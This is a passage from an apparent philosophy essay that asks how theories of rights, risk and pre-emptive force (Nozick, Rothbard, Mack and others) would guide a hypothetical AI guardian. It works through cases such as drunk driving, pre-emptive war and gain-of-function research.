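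The repairs that McCarthy and Sobel proposed treat a small risk or a slight itch as an easily justified infringement. On Mack's view, neither is an infringement, so there is nothing to justify or compensate. Rights can remain as strict as libertarians want because they never covered these cases. A guardian could apply this idea fairly easily, since it would not have to weigh one person's rights against another's convenience.

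Mack states the idea more formally as an "anti-paralysis" postulate, which Mark Friedman discusses in the blog post *Justifying the Minimal State, Part II*. The postulate is that we should avoid specifying people's rights in ways that systematically prevent them from exercising those rights or living in the ways the rights are meant to protect. Mack applies this to very small risks and concludes that banning them all would leave everyone with fewer permissible actions.

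The postulate clearly rules out banning all risk, but it less clearly permits driving. People lived full lives before there were cars, and many still do without them in cities with good trains. People could go about their lives under a speed limit of either 20 or 30 miles an hour in every town, though the lower limit would save some pedestrians. The postulate excludes the extremes and leaves the choice between these limits open. It also protects pedestrians as well as drivers, because drivers' elbow room can reduce other people's, as when traffic is so fast that a mother won't let her son walk to school.

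Mack also holds that a minor intrusion is impermissible if done maliciously, because it then shows disregard for the other person. A man may burn leaves to clear his garden, but not to annoy his neighbour. By the same reasoning, a sober man who drives past an enemy's house only to expose the enemy to a tiny risk might lose the protection of elbow room. Mack does not discuss this case, and it would be odd for a guardian to stop one of two cars driven in the same way because of its driver's motive.

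Mack also uses the postulate to suggest how Nozick could justify making people pay for protection. If too many people refused to contribute, there would be too little protection for anyone's rights. Friedman objects that the police can refuse to help those who haven't paid, so the argument works for national defence but not for ordinary policing. The dispute shows that two libertarians can accept the postulate but disagree about whether it permits a tax, because they disagree about what counts as paralysis.

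The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015) doubts that this kind of difficulty can be overcome. She thinks people who reject adding up costs and benefits across different people have offered no coherent rule for risky conduct that isn't a version of the same thing. Elbow room seems open to her challenge, because we would naturally decide between limits of 20 and 30 miles an hour by asking how much time the higher limit saves and how many people it kills.

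### What convention can settle

When rights leave open a choice between limits, a society can adopt a rule and expect everyone to follow it. Some of these rules should not trouble a believer in natural rights. For example, natural rights don't favour driving on the left or the right. But once everyone keeps left, a man who keeps right is likely to kill somebody, and he knows it. The convention has made driving on the right dangerous, so the ordinary right not to be run over is enough to forbid it.

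A speed limit is different because it also determines how much danger people must put up with. If a town raises its limit from 20 to 40, drivers save time but pedestrians are less safe. Calling the new speed "normal" does not show that the pedestrians had no right to the old one. All three theories depend on convention here. Fried's depends on which risks are normal, Fletcher's on how people customarily drive, and Mack's on how much room people need in a society that has built its houses far from its shops.

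Some libertarians accept that they need help of this kind to apply their principles. Billy Christmas (2016) argues in *The Possibility of Thick Libertarianism* that somebody must interpret what people did before the non-aggression principle can be applied. In most of England, for instance, a stranger may walk up your garden path and knock on the door. Suppose a woman arrives from a war-torn country where nobody enters another person's land unannounced. A neighbour comes to welcome her, and she draws a weapon. She believes she is defending herself, while the neighbour believes she has attacked him. Both of them accept the ban on aggression, so the ban doesn't determine whose understanding should count.

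Christmas does not discuss dangerous driving, but the point applies to it too. A driver who passes a cyclist with half a metre to spare may be acting normally in one city and threatening the cyclist in another. Christmas also quotes Barnett's requirement that people must be able to find out where the boundaries are before a dispute arises. That is a good argument for conventions such as speed limits, which a driver can read, because he can't work out from first principles how much leeway he has.

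Christmas doesn't think a judge should just adopt the beliefs of the people around him. In one of his cases, a white man quarrels with a black man, sees him reach into his jacket and shoots him dead. The shooter honestly took the movement for an attack, partly because of his prejudice. If most of the town shared that prejudice, its conventions would support him. So the judge needs moral reasons for preferring one understanding to another, and Christmas argues that he can't get them from the non-aggression principle alone. A guardian that enforced local custom would have the same problem, for example in a town where everyone except the cyclists agrees that cyclists ride at their own risk.

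Libertarians could try to avoid this problem by appealing to ownership. A road's owner can set its rules, and anyone who drives on it accepts them. A drunk who enters a road whose owner forbids drunk driving is trespassing, so a guardian could stop him without any theory of risk. Christmas expects that streets would have a code of conduct whoever owned them, although people would still disagree about how to interpret it. This solution works for people on the road, but not for a family asleep in a house beside it, who never agreed to the owner's rules and may be in danger if he permits racing.

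### Three drivers

A careful, sober person may drive under Fried's, Fletcher's and Mack's views, and under any likely convention, so a guardian would leave him alone. Under Fletcher's view, the guardian might still have to make him compensate a pedestrian he hit.

The views differ more over a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.15%. If people would refuse to let one another drive in that state, he is outside Fried's pool of shared risks, and a guardian could treat his driving as force from the moment he sets off. Under Fletcher's test, he would owe damages if he hurt someone, but a guardian would need some further reason to stop him first. Mack's elbow room doesn't protect him, because nobody has to drive drunk to live his own life. But Mack's account of which intrusions are too minor to count doesn't imply that every avoidable risk is aggression, so it remains open whether the driver's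 small chance of hitting any particular person crosses a boundary.

Convention gives a definite answer about the drunk driver, but the answer varies from place to place. Utah's limit is 0.05%, while neighbouring Nevada's is 0.08%. A man at 0.06% who drives from Nevada into Utah goes over the limit at the state line, though he is no more dangerous than he was a minute earlier. If a guardian took its definition of aggression from local law, the driver would become an aggressor at the border. This is tolerable in a traffic code, which has to set the limit somewhere, but much stranger in an account of natural rights, which are supposed to be the same in both states.

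The third driver goes at 90 miles an hour on an empty road with a limit of 30. Britain's Highway Code gives a stopping distance of about 23 metres at 30 miles an hour, and the same method gives about 150 metres at 90. If the road only looks empty, a child may step out from behind a hedge, and the driver would have almost no chance of stopping in time. He then resembles the drunk, because few people would admit such driving to a risk pool, it endangers others far more than they endanger him, and he doesn't need to do it.

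If the road really is empty, with no houses near it, the driver has nobody to trade with, endanger or crowd out. He breaks the speed limit, but a guardian that stopped him would be enforcing a rule without protecting anyone, unless the road's owner had forbidden his speed. Hurd would say much the same even if a child had been behind the hedge and stayed there. She argues that a risk is only a measure of what we don't know, and that a pure risk wrongs nobody if the person exposed never learns of it. She still thinks the criminal law may punish reckless drivers, because they are blameworthy whether or not they hurt anyone. A guardian that may act only against force and fraud could not use that justification, because on her view the driver has wronged no one.

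## Does it matter whether someone must still choose to do wrong?

A man who drives through a village at 90 miles an hour could kill a child without doing anything else wrong. Suppose another man with a bad driving record has just bought a fast car. He may be as likely to kill somebody with it in the next ten years as the first man is on this trip. Most people would let a guardian stop the first man but not take the car from the second, and no threshold of probability can explain the difference. Several writers have therefore tried to base the distinction on what a person has already done.

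Nozick came to this question through a problem in his own argument. He had argued that a dominant protection agency may ban unreliable methods of justice because they put its clients at risk. But a rival agency that signs up new clients also becomes more dangerous to everyone else. If risk justifies that ban, it might also justify forbidding people to join the rival, which Nozick did not want to permit. He turned to the example of war, where people already distinguish an attack from a build-up of strength.

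### The countdown

According to what Nozick calls the usual doctrine, country X may strike first if country Y is about to attack it. X may also strike if Y has announced that it will attack once its forces reach a certain level and expects to reach that level soon. But X may not go to war just because Y is getting stronger and strong nations sometimes attack their neighbours.

Something other than a higher probability of war sets the first two cases apart, as Nozick's thought experiment shows. Suppose neutral experts put the chance that the arming neighbour will attack within ten years at 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05. Now suppose instead that Y has a new device that will conquer X with exactly that probability and otherwise do nothing. Y is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. X would then be permitted to attack, or to threaten to attack unless Y dismantles the device within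 two days. Nozick thinks X may defend itself even if Y is spinning a roulette wheel with a 0.025 chance of inflicting the damage of war. But X may not attack a neighbour that is merely arming, even if the chance of war is the same.

Nozick explains this by how the harm would relate to what Y has already done. Once the countdown is running, Y's leaders have decided to attack and need do nothing more, though soldiers may still have to obey orders. The arming neighbour will cause harm only if its leaders later decide to attack, and having a large army may make that decision more likely.

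Probability still matters for acts that need no further decision. Nozick says that others may forbid such an act if it creates a "high enough" probability of a dangerous boundary crossing, but again gives no figure. The distinction explains why a guardian should leave the man with the new car alone, but not why it should stop a speeding driver and let a careful one continue, since either could kill somebody without a further decision to do wrong.

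### How early may anyone step in?

Nozick tentatively suggests that people may not forbid an act that can cause harm only if the agent later makes a major decision to do wrong. To apply this further-decision principle, we imagine that nothing could persuade the agent to make that decision. If the act would then be harmless, others may not forbid it, unless the agent is already planning to do the wrong and the act is a step in that plan.

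He mentions several versions, which differ in how long others must wait. Suppose a man decides on Monday to blow up his rival's house. On Tuesday he buys explosives, and on Wednesday he sets a timer that he can switch off until one minute before the explosion.

- The weakest version lets others forbid wrong decisions and any action based on them, as well as dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision. A guardian could stop the man on Tuesday.
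- A stricter version lets others forbid only the last wrong decision needed to produce the harm. The guardian would probably have to wait until he set the timer on Wednesday.
- The strictest version lets others forbid only the passing of the last clear point at which he could reverse that decision. The guardian would have to wait until the final minute.

Yudkowsky's Sysop would be following the weakest version, since it stops a man while he is still making a laser to point at somebody's home. Under the strictest version, if Y could cancel the countdown until the last hour, X would have to wait until then, which conflicts with Nozick's own example, where X may strike earlier in the week. In a footnote, Nozick allows that a process may already be under way even if the agent has to reaffirm his old decision, which fits the weaker versions better. He doesn't choose between the versions, because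 all of them protect people who join a rival agency. A guardian's builders would have to choose, and the strictest version would leave almost no time to correct a mistake.

The criminal law similarly distinguishes preparing a crime from attempting it. In *Preempting Oneself*, an article on pre-emptive action, the legal scholar Leo Katz (1999) explains that the law treats a man who has not yet crossed the line into an attempt as still somehow "within his rights", however likely he is to go further. Katz assumes for the sake of the article that this is correct, but he finds it odd that we should have to wait for "an attack we know perfectly well is coming" only because it has not officially begun.

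International lawyers have recently argued about the same point. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt goes further with his "last window of opportunity" test, under which a country may strike if it must act at once to defend itself in any meaningful way and the other side has "irrevocably committed itself to attack." *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, counts at most four states in favour of this test and 120 against.

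The argument became urgent in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. In 2022 Schmitt had required that the other side be able to attack and have decided to. After the strikes, he wrote that it might be enough for the other side to be likely to acquire the ability soon. The international law blog Opinio Juris asks whether "soon" means a week, a month or a year. Another, Völkerrechtsblog, points out that Israel would also have to show that Iran's leaders were irrevocably committed to using a bomb once they had one, and that nobody has offered concrete evidence of this. Nozick's principle seems to give the same answer, since building a weapon is a form of arming unless the builder has already decided to use it for an attack. But a government can keep such a decision secret, which makes the principle hard to apply.

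Schmitt's test and Nozick's strictest version measure different things, though they sound alike. Schmitt's test looks to the victim's last chance to defend itself, while Nozick's last clear point is when the attacker can no longer turn back. The victim may lose its last chance before the attacker reaches that point. Nozick thinks it is not absurd to make people wait even if waiting leaves them weaker, at least while the other side has not committed itself to doing wrong and has good reasons for its actions.

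### Bank alarms and a violent drug

Someone who publishes the plans of a bank's alarm system makes burglary easier, but no burglary will happen unless a reader decides to commit one. Nozick's principle, in its first form, protects the publisher. It would protect him even if a burglary were almost certain, and it would likewise seem to protect someone who published the plans for a weapon.

Nozick says the clearest candidates for a ban are acts that nobody could have any reason to do except to help others do wrong, but he wonders whether one can always imagine an eccentric with a legitimate reason. The publisher might, for example, collect alarm diagrams and want to share them with other collectors. Nozick leaves the question open because he needs the principle only for people who join protection agencies, which they can do for legitimate reasons such as self-defence.

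Nozick is firmer about someone who persuades others to do wrong. He thinks that excusing the persuader because the others could have refused may rest on a picture of responsibility as a bucket, in which whatever one person takes leaves less for the next. Two men who commit a murder together may each receive the full punishment, so the guilt of the person who acts need not reduce the guilt of the person who persuaded him. The persuader has already done his part to bring about the wrong, and he no longer controls what happens next. This gives a guardian grounds to treat a man who hires a killer differently from a man who publishes a diagram, although in both cases the harm depends on somebody else's decision.

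A harder problem arises when an act changes the agent's own later decisions. Katz imagines a scientist, Dr Yu, who takes a herb that makes people violent, hoping to turn it into a life-saving medicine. He hires bodyguards and goes to a party. When a child starts screaming, he throws a sharp object at the child, intending to kill, and the bodyguards only just deflect it. He later says he did not feel at all insane.

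Katz asks whether Dr Yu is guilty of attempted murder, but admits he can't decide. The case also raises a difficulty for Nozick's test, though Katz doesn't use it that way. Suppose Dr Yu had gone to the party without bodyguards. Taking the herb would be harmless if he could never decide to kill, but the herb makes him decide to kill. If that decision counts as a free choice, a guardian must let him take the herb and go to the party. If it counts as an effect of the herb, the guardian can stop him, but then it is hard to say which other decisions count as effects. Alcohol makes some men violent, and so does joining a gang. Katz says that drug laws rest in good part on the belief that drug use leads to crime, even though taking a drug may be harmless in itself, and the further-decision principle was supposed to rule out that kind of reasoning.

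### A luxury hotel with a fence

Nozick uses "preventive restraint" for any restriction meant to reduce the risk that people will violate others' rights. Examples include locking someone up because he is expected to commit a crime, making someone report to an official every week, and gun control. Nozick can't condemn all such restrictions merely because the people restrained may turn out to be harmless, since his minimal state also forbids private justice in advance, even to people who would have punished only the guilty.

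The further-decision principle lets him distinguish some of these cases. He says that restraint may seem legitimate when people view someone as unable to make a future decision, and so as one of the "mechanisms now set into operation." He asks whether the same might apply to someone who can't decide *against* doing wrong. But under the principle, nobody may restrain a person if the feared harm really depends on a decision that person has not yet made.

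Many people who object to preventive detention accept quarantine, perhaps partly because an infection can spread without anyone choosing to do wrong. A man with a dangerous infection can pass it on by breathing, while a man with a violent past has to decide to attack. The explanation is not perfect, because the infected man may also decide whether to stay at home, but he can go out and cause a death without wanting to hurt anyone.

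Even when restraint is permissible, the principle of compensation applies, and Nozick thinks it would be almost impossible to satisfy in an ordinary prison. He imagines instead a pleasant area with resort hotels and sports facilities, surrounded by a guarded fence. Residents might have to pay for their rooms and meals, but no more than they usually spent on rent and food, and only if they could still earn about as much as before. If people outside tried to get sent there, the place would be more luxurious than compensation requires.

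At $200 a night, keeping 10,000 people in such a place would cost $730 million a year. Nozick's aim is to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to recommend building one. He also asks whether any amount of luxury could make up for living among so many dangerous people. A community too poor to pay could still restrain someone, but only if its members gave up enough to be about as badly off as the person they restrained. Nozick concludes that little, if any, preventive restraint is legitimate.

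The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Danger* that a responsible but dangerous person can become liable to restrictions on his liberty, much as a culpable attacker becomes liable to defensive force. They point out that the criminal law already stretches to cover such people, and so punishes some who have not yet done anything culpable. Restraining them openly would at least avoid calling them criminals. But they also say nobody has satisfactorily established the principles that would justify and limit such restraint. A guardian would need those principles, because without them it could restrain anyone whose predicted conduct looked bad enough.

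### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard, who accused Nozick of opening the way to any tyranny, wanted a rule that leaves less to judgement. He argues in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982) that a person may use force only against somebody who has begun an overt act of physical invasion, or an overt act that threatens one imminently. In his example, Smith, who has an abnormal fear of frowns, sees Jones frowning at him from across the street, believes that Jones is about to shoot him, and shoots first. Smith is the aggressor, even if his belief was sincere. He would have been justified in firing if Jones had pulled out a gun and pointed it at him. Neither vague threats about the future nor simply owning a weapon would be enough.

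Rothbard quotes Barnett's requirement that the act be "something more than mere preparation" and more than "risky". Barnett had also required a specific intent to commit a crime, but later dropped this requirement and said the action mattered more than the intent.

This rule could justify stopping the man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate, because he points a gun at her. It would probably also let X attack the device, since Y has already started the countdown, although Rothbard doesn't discuss that case. But a week may be too long for the threat to count as imminent.

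Rothbard combines the rule with a strict burden of proof. In most civil cases, a plaintiff wins if the evidence is slightly more than 50% in his favour. Rothbard thinks this is hardly better than chance, and would require proof beyond a reasonable doubt in every case. In his view, if we are unsure whether somebody is committing aggression, we should do nothing, because it is better to fail to stop an aggressive act than to commit one ourselves.

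For Rothbard, a reasonable mistake is no excuse either. In *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), a shopkeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. The jury found for the policeman, but an appeal court reversed this on the ground that the shopkeeper had acted reasonably. Rothbard sides with the jury. By the same standard, a guardian that disabled a harmless machine would itself be an aggressor, however good its evidence had seemed, so it would have a strong reason to wait.

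Rothbard accepts that waiting makes life more dangerous for victims, but replies that it also makes life safer for people who might otherwise be shot because someone took a frown for a threat. In his view, the law can only move risk from one person to another, not reduce it overall, so it needs some principle other than safety to decide who should bear it. This is a reasonable answer when the two dangers are about the same size, as they are for Smith and Jones. It is less convincing when waiting would endanger a whole city to spare one man an inconvenience. Rothbard would refuse to make that comparison, because he thinks risk is subjective and can't be added up across people.

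Ferzan (2004), in *Defending Imminence*, gives a different reason to wait, which doesn't depend on refusing such comparisons. She argues that self-defence is a limited right to respond to aggression, not a general permission to do whatever one's safety requires. On this view, imminence is the "actus reus for aggression", meaning the guilty act someone must commit to count legally as an aggressor. A woman who shoots a man because he might attack her next year may need to do it, but she is not responding to anything he has done.

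### Robbers at a pizza restaurant

Warren also rejects thresholds, but relies on the ordinary idea of an aggressive action instead of a legal rule. Warren proposes that a person's right of self-defence begins when somebody starts what we would ordinarily call an aggressive action, and that we should not try to define such actions by how likely they are to cross a boundary. Known robbers who meet for pizza have made a robbery more likely but, unlike the burglar with a gun, have not started one.

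This works well for several of the earlier puzzles. The man with 100,000 revolvers is performing an aggressive action, however small his chance of killing his neighbour. The same seems true of a country that uses a device with a one-in-forty chance of conquering its neighbour. We recognise both as attacks without needing to know the odds.

But people don't always agree on what an attack looks like. Warren mentions Jordan Neely, an unarmed man who was threatening passengers on a New York subway train. Daniel Penny and several other passengers restrained him, and he died. A jury acquitted Penny of negligent homicide. Warren thinks the idea of aggressive action covers the case, though it doesn't settle how much force the passengers could use. Whether someone appears to be attacking also depends on who is judging, as in Christmas's case of the prejudiced shooter. A guardian would have to learn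 the ordinary idea of aggressive action from people who share such prejudices.

Warren admits in a footnote that his proposal would "not obviously handle" bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. This is a large gap, because drunk drivers, like most people whose mistakes could kill a great many others, are not starting what we would ordinarily call an attack.

### Poison in a salt mine

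Suppose a company buries drums of poison in an old salt mine and seals the entrance. Its engineers believe the mine is dry. Outside geologists think there is a one-in-forty chance that water will reach the drums within thirty years and carry the poison into the drinking water of 10 million people. Nobody could see or taste the poison, but it would cause 2,000 extra cancer deaths a year for fifty years, or 100,000 in all.

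The weakest version of Nozick's principle gives a guardian no reason to hold back, because once the company has sealed the mine, the poison can escape without anyone making another decision. This version allows a guardian to forbid dangerous acts of that kind even if the agent means well. The chance of disaster is also one in forty, the same as on Nozick's roulette wheel. But Y was gambling with a war it was willing to inflict, and Nozick doesn't say that this chance is high enough when the harm would be an accident.

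The stricter versions are less useful because they let others forbid only a *wrong* decision, and the engineers may not have made one if they took every reasonable precaution. If they were careless, the guardian can object to that, but it then needs a theory of negligence to determine what they should have done.

Suppose instead that the company leaves the mine open and keeps it dry with pumps, so that the poison will escape only if the pumps stop. If a future manager switches them off to save money, he makes a further wrong decision, and the principle seems to bar a guardian from stopping the company until then. If he forgets to repair them, he doesn't decide anything. The danger is the same either way, but the guardian would have to predict which kind of failure was more likely before it knew whether it was allowed to stop the burial.

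On Rothbard's rule, the guardian could not act when the company buried the drums, because they are in the company's own mine and it has not begun to invade anyone's property. Even after the poison reached the water, the guardian might have to leave the company alone. Rothbard counts visible smoke as an invasion in itself, but he permits particles that people can't detect with their senses, as he permits radio waves, until somebody proves that they do harm. The proof must show beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular polluter harmed a particular victim, and a statistical correlation is not enough.

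Suppose 18,000 people in the area would die of cancer each year anyway. With the extra 2,000, there is only a one-in-ten chance that the poison caused any particular death, so no family could prove its case even by the ordinary civil standard. Rothbard considers a similar complaint that victims of air pollution can almost never prove which polluter harmed them. If that is true, he says, "we must assent uncomplainingly." A guardian with much better instruments might trace the poison into each patient's body, but only after the patient was ill.

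Burying waste is not an aggressive action in Warren's ordinary sense either. The stricter view of rights that he compares with Nozick's makes an exception for an imminent moral catastrophe. His example is Professor Evil, whose machine will destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren thinks it would be right to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but he explains this mainly by the scientist's aggression, whereas the engineers want nobody to die.

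The exception doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but it would probably apply too late. The disaster might become imminent only when water was about to reach the drums, and by then the drums might be impossible to remove. The builders could let the guardian act at the last moment when removal was still possible, as in Schmitt's last window of opportunity. But Schmitt also requires a commitment to attack, and the engineers have made none. If the builders dropped that requirement, they would have to decide whether a one-in-forty chance of 100,000 deaths was enough to justify acting.

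## Would gain-of-function research count as force?

Virologists who do gain-of-function research are in much the same position as the engineers at the salt mine. They don't want anyone to die, but an accident could kill people all over the world. Selgelid (2016) explains in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the US government, that scientists usually make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent to learn how it might cause a pandemic, so that health authorities can watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines and drugs.

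The best-known experiments concerned H5N1 bird flu, which has killed many of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes from one person to another. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced in 2011 that his team had produced a strain that could spread between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team reached the same general conclusion by a different method. Both teams used ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, to find out whether a strain that spreads between people could arise naturally.

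This work creates two dangers. The virus might escape by accident, without further wrongdoing by anyone, or somebody might use the published results to make a weapon. Because of the danger of misuse, a US advisory board recommended leaving the methods out of the published papers, but it later approved publishing revised versions in full.

### How likely is an escape?

The fullest public debate about accidents took place in 2014 and 2015. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) started from American records of work with dangerous agents, which showed four infections among workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, over about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year. Models of flu gave a 5% to 60% chance that one such infection would spread out of control. Multiplying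 the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

They then estimated that a pandemic of the new strain would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. They assumed that it would infect 24% to 38% of the world's people, as past flu pandemics had, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The 2 million figure looks like a mistake, since their own lowest inputs give about 17 million. Their expected toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

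Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons the result might be too high or too low. Most such work took place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, so the true accident rate at level 3 was probably higher.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that the estimate ignored how his laboratory worked. He noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he began with a risk below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by 10 for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, and reduced it again for vaccination and antiviral drugs. With ten workers, that meant less than one infection every million years. He also cut the chance of further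 spread by a factor of 100 because treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because they would be in quarantine, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets. The result was less than one escape every 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called several of these factors arbitrary. The workers in the accident records often had vaccines and prompt treatment already, so Fouchier counted that protection twice. They also pointed out that finding no viral infections in n laboratory-years shows only that the yearly rate is probably below 3/n. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, that upper limit would be about 0.15%, not far below their own figure of 0.2%.

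Their best argument concerns human error. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. Airtight cabinets and vaccinated workers do not protect the people who receive the wrong sample.

Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory may be much safer than average, but his final figure isn't credible. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that he overlooked an escape route, and that the true yearly risk in that case is 0.01%. This possibility alone gives a risk of one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

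A later estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific fell between the two. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%, and judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents. Doubling the accident figure to include misuse, then multiplying by four on the assumption that three-quarters of the work happens abroad, gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide. A review of incidents, *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (2022), gave no such figure. It found a "clear but small" risk from laboratory accidents and a hard-to-quantify risk from misuse.

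All these estimates describe older laboratories and rely on patchy records. In a draft policy of August 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed to improve the records by requiring institutions it funds to report every incident at the two highest safety levels, including potential exposures, according to NIH's table of proposed changes (2026).

### One programme and 8 billion people

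Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme has a 0.05% chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 0.5% of humanity, or 40 million of 8 billion people. Each person's yearly risk of death is 0.0005 × 0.005, or 2.5 in a million, and the expected toll is 0.0005 × 40 million, or 20,000 deaths a year. Nozick, Fletcher and the others whose tests appear below did not apply them to such a programme, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories.

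The risk to any one person is small, roughly the same as the chance that a car journey of about 200 miles kills somebody at American road death rates. But the programme imposes that risk on everyone in the world at once.

If force is defined by a threshold for each person's risk, the verdict depends on where the builders set the threshold. At one in a million per year, the programme uses force against everybody alive. At one in 100,000, it uses force against nobody, although the expected death toll is still 20,000. Even the stricter threshold would permit the work if three separate institutions each did a third of it, because each would add only about 0.8 in a million to each person's risk.

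Instead of setting a threshold, Martin Smith asks whether the harm would need a special explanation. His test might permit the programme too, because a virus that got past sealed cabinets, vaccination and quarantine would need one. But the CDC incidents suggest that one person with a mislabelled sample can bypass all these safeguards, and such a mistake needs much less explanation.

Fletcher's reciprocity test gives a clearer answer. A laboratory in Rotterdam imposes a risk on a farmer in Laos, and neither he nor anyone else in a country without such laboratories imposes a comparable risk in return. Most Dutch and American citizens take no part in the research either, even if both countries run such programmes and could be said to endanger each other equally. The risk is therefore non-reciprocal, but that alone would not permit a guardian to close the laboratory before anyone was hurt.

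The programme could not pay for the harm caused by the pandemic. At $10 million for each death, 40 million deaths would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world produces in a year. Paying everyone in advance for the risk would cost $25 per person each year, or $200 billion in total, and no laboratory has even that much. A guardian that let people impose a risk only if they could pay for the harm would have to forbid the programme.

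Under Nozick's principle of compensation, the people who ban gain-of-function research would probably owe the virologists little. When the US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, the pause affected 18 of more than 250 federally funded projects on flu and coronaviruses, and the same scientists could still do other work on infectious disease. A virologist who loses one line of research is like the factory owner who has to use his second-best process. So the principle would do almost nothing to discourage an unjustified ban.

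The further-decision principle covers only one of the two dangers. The virus can escape without anyone making a further decision to do wrong, so the principle doesn't protect the programme, and a guardian could forbid it if an escape were likely enough. If the programme's whole risk of 2.5 in a million came instead from a terrorist who might read the published paper, the harm would depend on his decision to attack. The principle would then protect the virologists, as it protects the man who publishes the plans of a bank's alarm.

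This difference matters little under the other tests. A threshold depends only on the probability of harm, so it applies to both dangers in the same way, and the farmer in Laos is as exposed to the terrorist as to the accident. If Gryphon was right that misuse and accidents are about equally serious, a guardian following the further-decision principle would ignore about half the danger.

A theft from the laboratory would also depend on someone later deciding to do wrong. But leaving a dangerous virus where people can steal it is at least careless, while publishing a true result in a scientific journal is what researchers are supposed to do. *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (2025), a post on the philosophy site Blog of the APA, asks how large the risk of enabling a future attacker must be before biologists should suppress a finding. It also points out that the researchers who usually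 decide this have careers that depend on the answer.

Publication is also permanent. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that once someone has published a method, anyone may use it at any time afterward, so asking who could misuse it today isn't enough. A man who publishes alarm plans can warn the bank to change its alarm, but nobody can change the human body in the same way. This seems a good reason to treat some publications more strictly than Nozick's principle would, though it doesn't show that publishing them is force.

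### Can benefits excuse the risk?

The programme's defenders would say that the 20,000 expected deaths should be weighed against the deaths the research might prevent. Fouchier points out that natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the last century, which makes them far more likely than a pandemic from a laboratory. This doesn't by itself excuse adding to the danger, but it means that even a modest contribution to preventing natural pandemics would be valuable.

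Suppose a natural pandemic has a one-in-30 chance of starting each year and would also kill 40 million people. The expected toll is about 1.3 million deaths a year, so research that reduced this toll by 1.5% would save 20,000 lives a year and offset its own expected harm. If a natural pandemic killed only 4 million people, the research would have to reduce the toll by 15% to offset the same harm.

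Experts disagree about whether the research does this. CDC scientists have said that mutations found in ferret experiments helped them recognise another bird flu, H7N9, as an immediate pandemic threat. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that there is no evidence this improved anyone's decisions, because nobody knows whether the strains the CDC flagged were more dangerous than others. The same mutation can also have different effects in different strains. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, whose views Selgelid summarises, see another benefit, arguing that only such an experiment could show with certainty that H5N1 was able to spread between mammals.

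Imperiale and Casadevall also reply to critics that if we can learn little about people from results in ferrets, the danger to people is as doubtful as the benefit. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the laboratory strain as certain to spread among humans. But the benefit depends on more conditions than the danger does. One strain in one freezer that can infect people is enough for a disaster, while a benefit requires that what scientists learn from that strain also holds for different strains in nature, and that health authorities then do something useful with it.

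Even a real benefit may not justify the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that these experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as safer laboratory studies, surveillance or better vaccines. If the dangerous programme would reduce deaths from natural pandemics by 1.5% and a safe one by 1.4%, only the extra 0.1 percentage points count in favour of the dangerous one. In the example, that is about 1,300 lives a year rather than 20,000.

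#### Benefits to people who never agreed

But if the benefits are real and no safer method would produce them, a guardian that minimised expected deaths would let the programme continue. It is less clear that a guardian enforcing rights could, because nobody asked the people at risk for their consent.

Under McCarthy's theory, a person may infringe a right against risk when enough good comes of it, even if the good goes to other people. So the lives saved in rich cities could justify a small risk to a farmer who will never get the vaccine. A strict follower of Nozick would object that this uses the farmer as a means to other people's safety.

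But the same follower might accept benefits to the farmer himself as full compensation, which need not be money. Suppose the programme adds 2.5 in a million to both a city-dweller's and the farmer's yearly risk of death. If it also removes 5 in a million from the city-dweller's risk through better vaccines, she is better off before anyone knows what will happen. If the farmer has no clinic and the programme removes only 0.5 in a million from his risk, his risk rises by 2 in a million, and benefits to the city-dweller can't make up for that.

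A guardian could apply this test person by person, without adding up gains and losses across the world. It could let the programme continue if the virologists' backers guaranteed the farmer a vaccine or paid him for the remaining risk. Selgelid, who treats justice as a matter of degree, similarly considers the research less acceptable if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if any harm goes uncompensated. He quotes the legal scholar Alta Charo, who expects the benefits to go disproportionately to wealthier people and countries.

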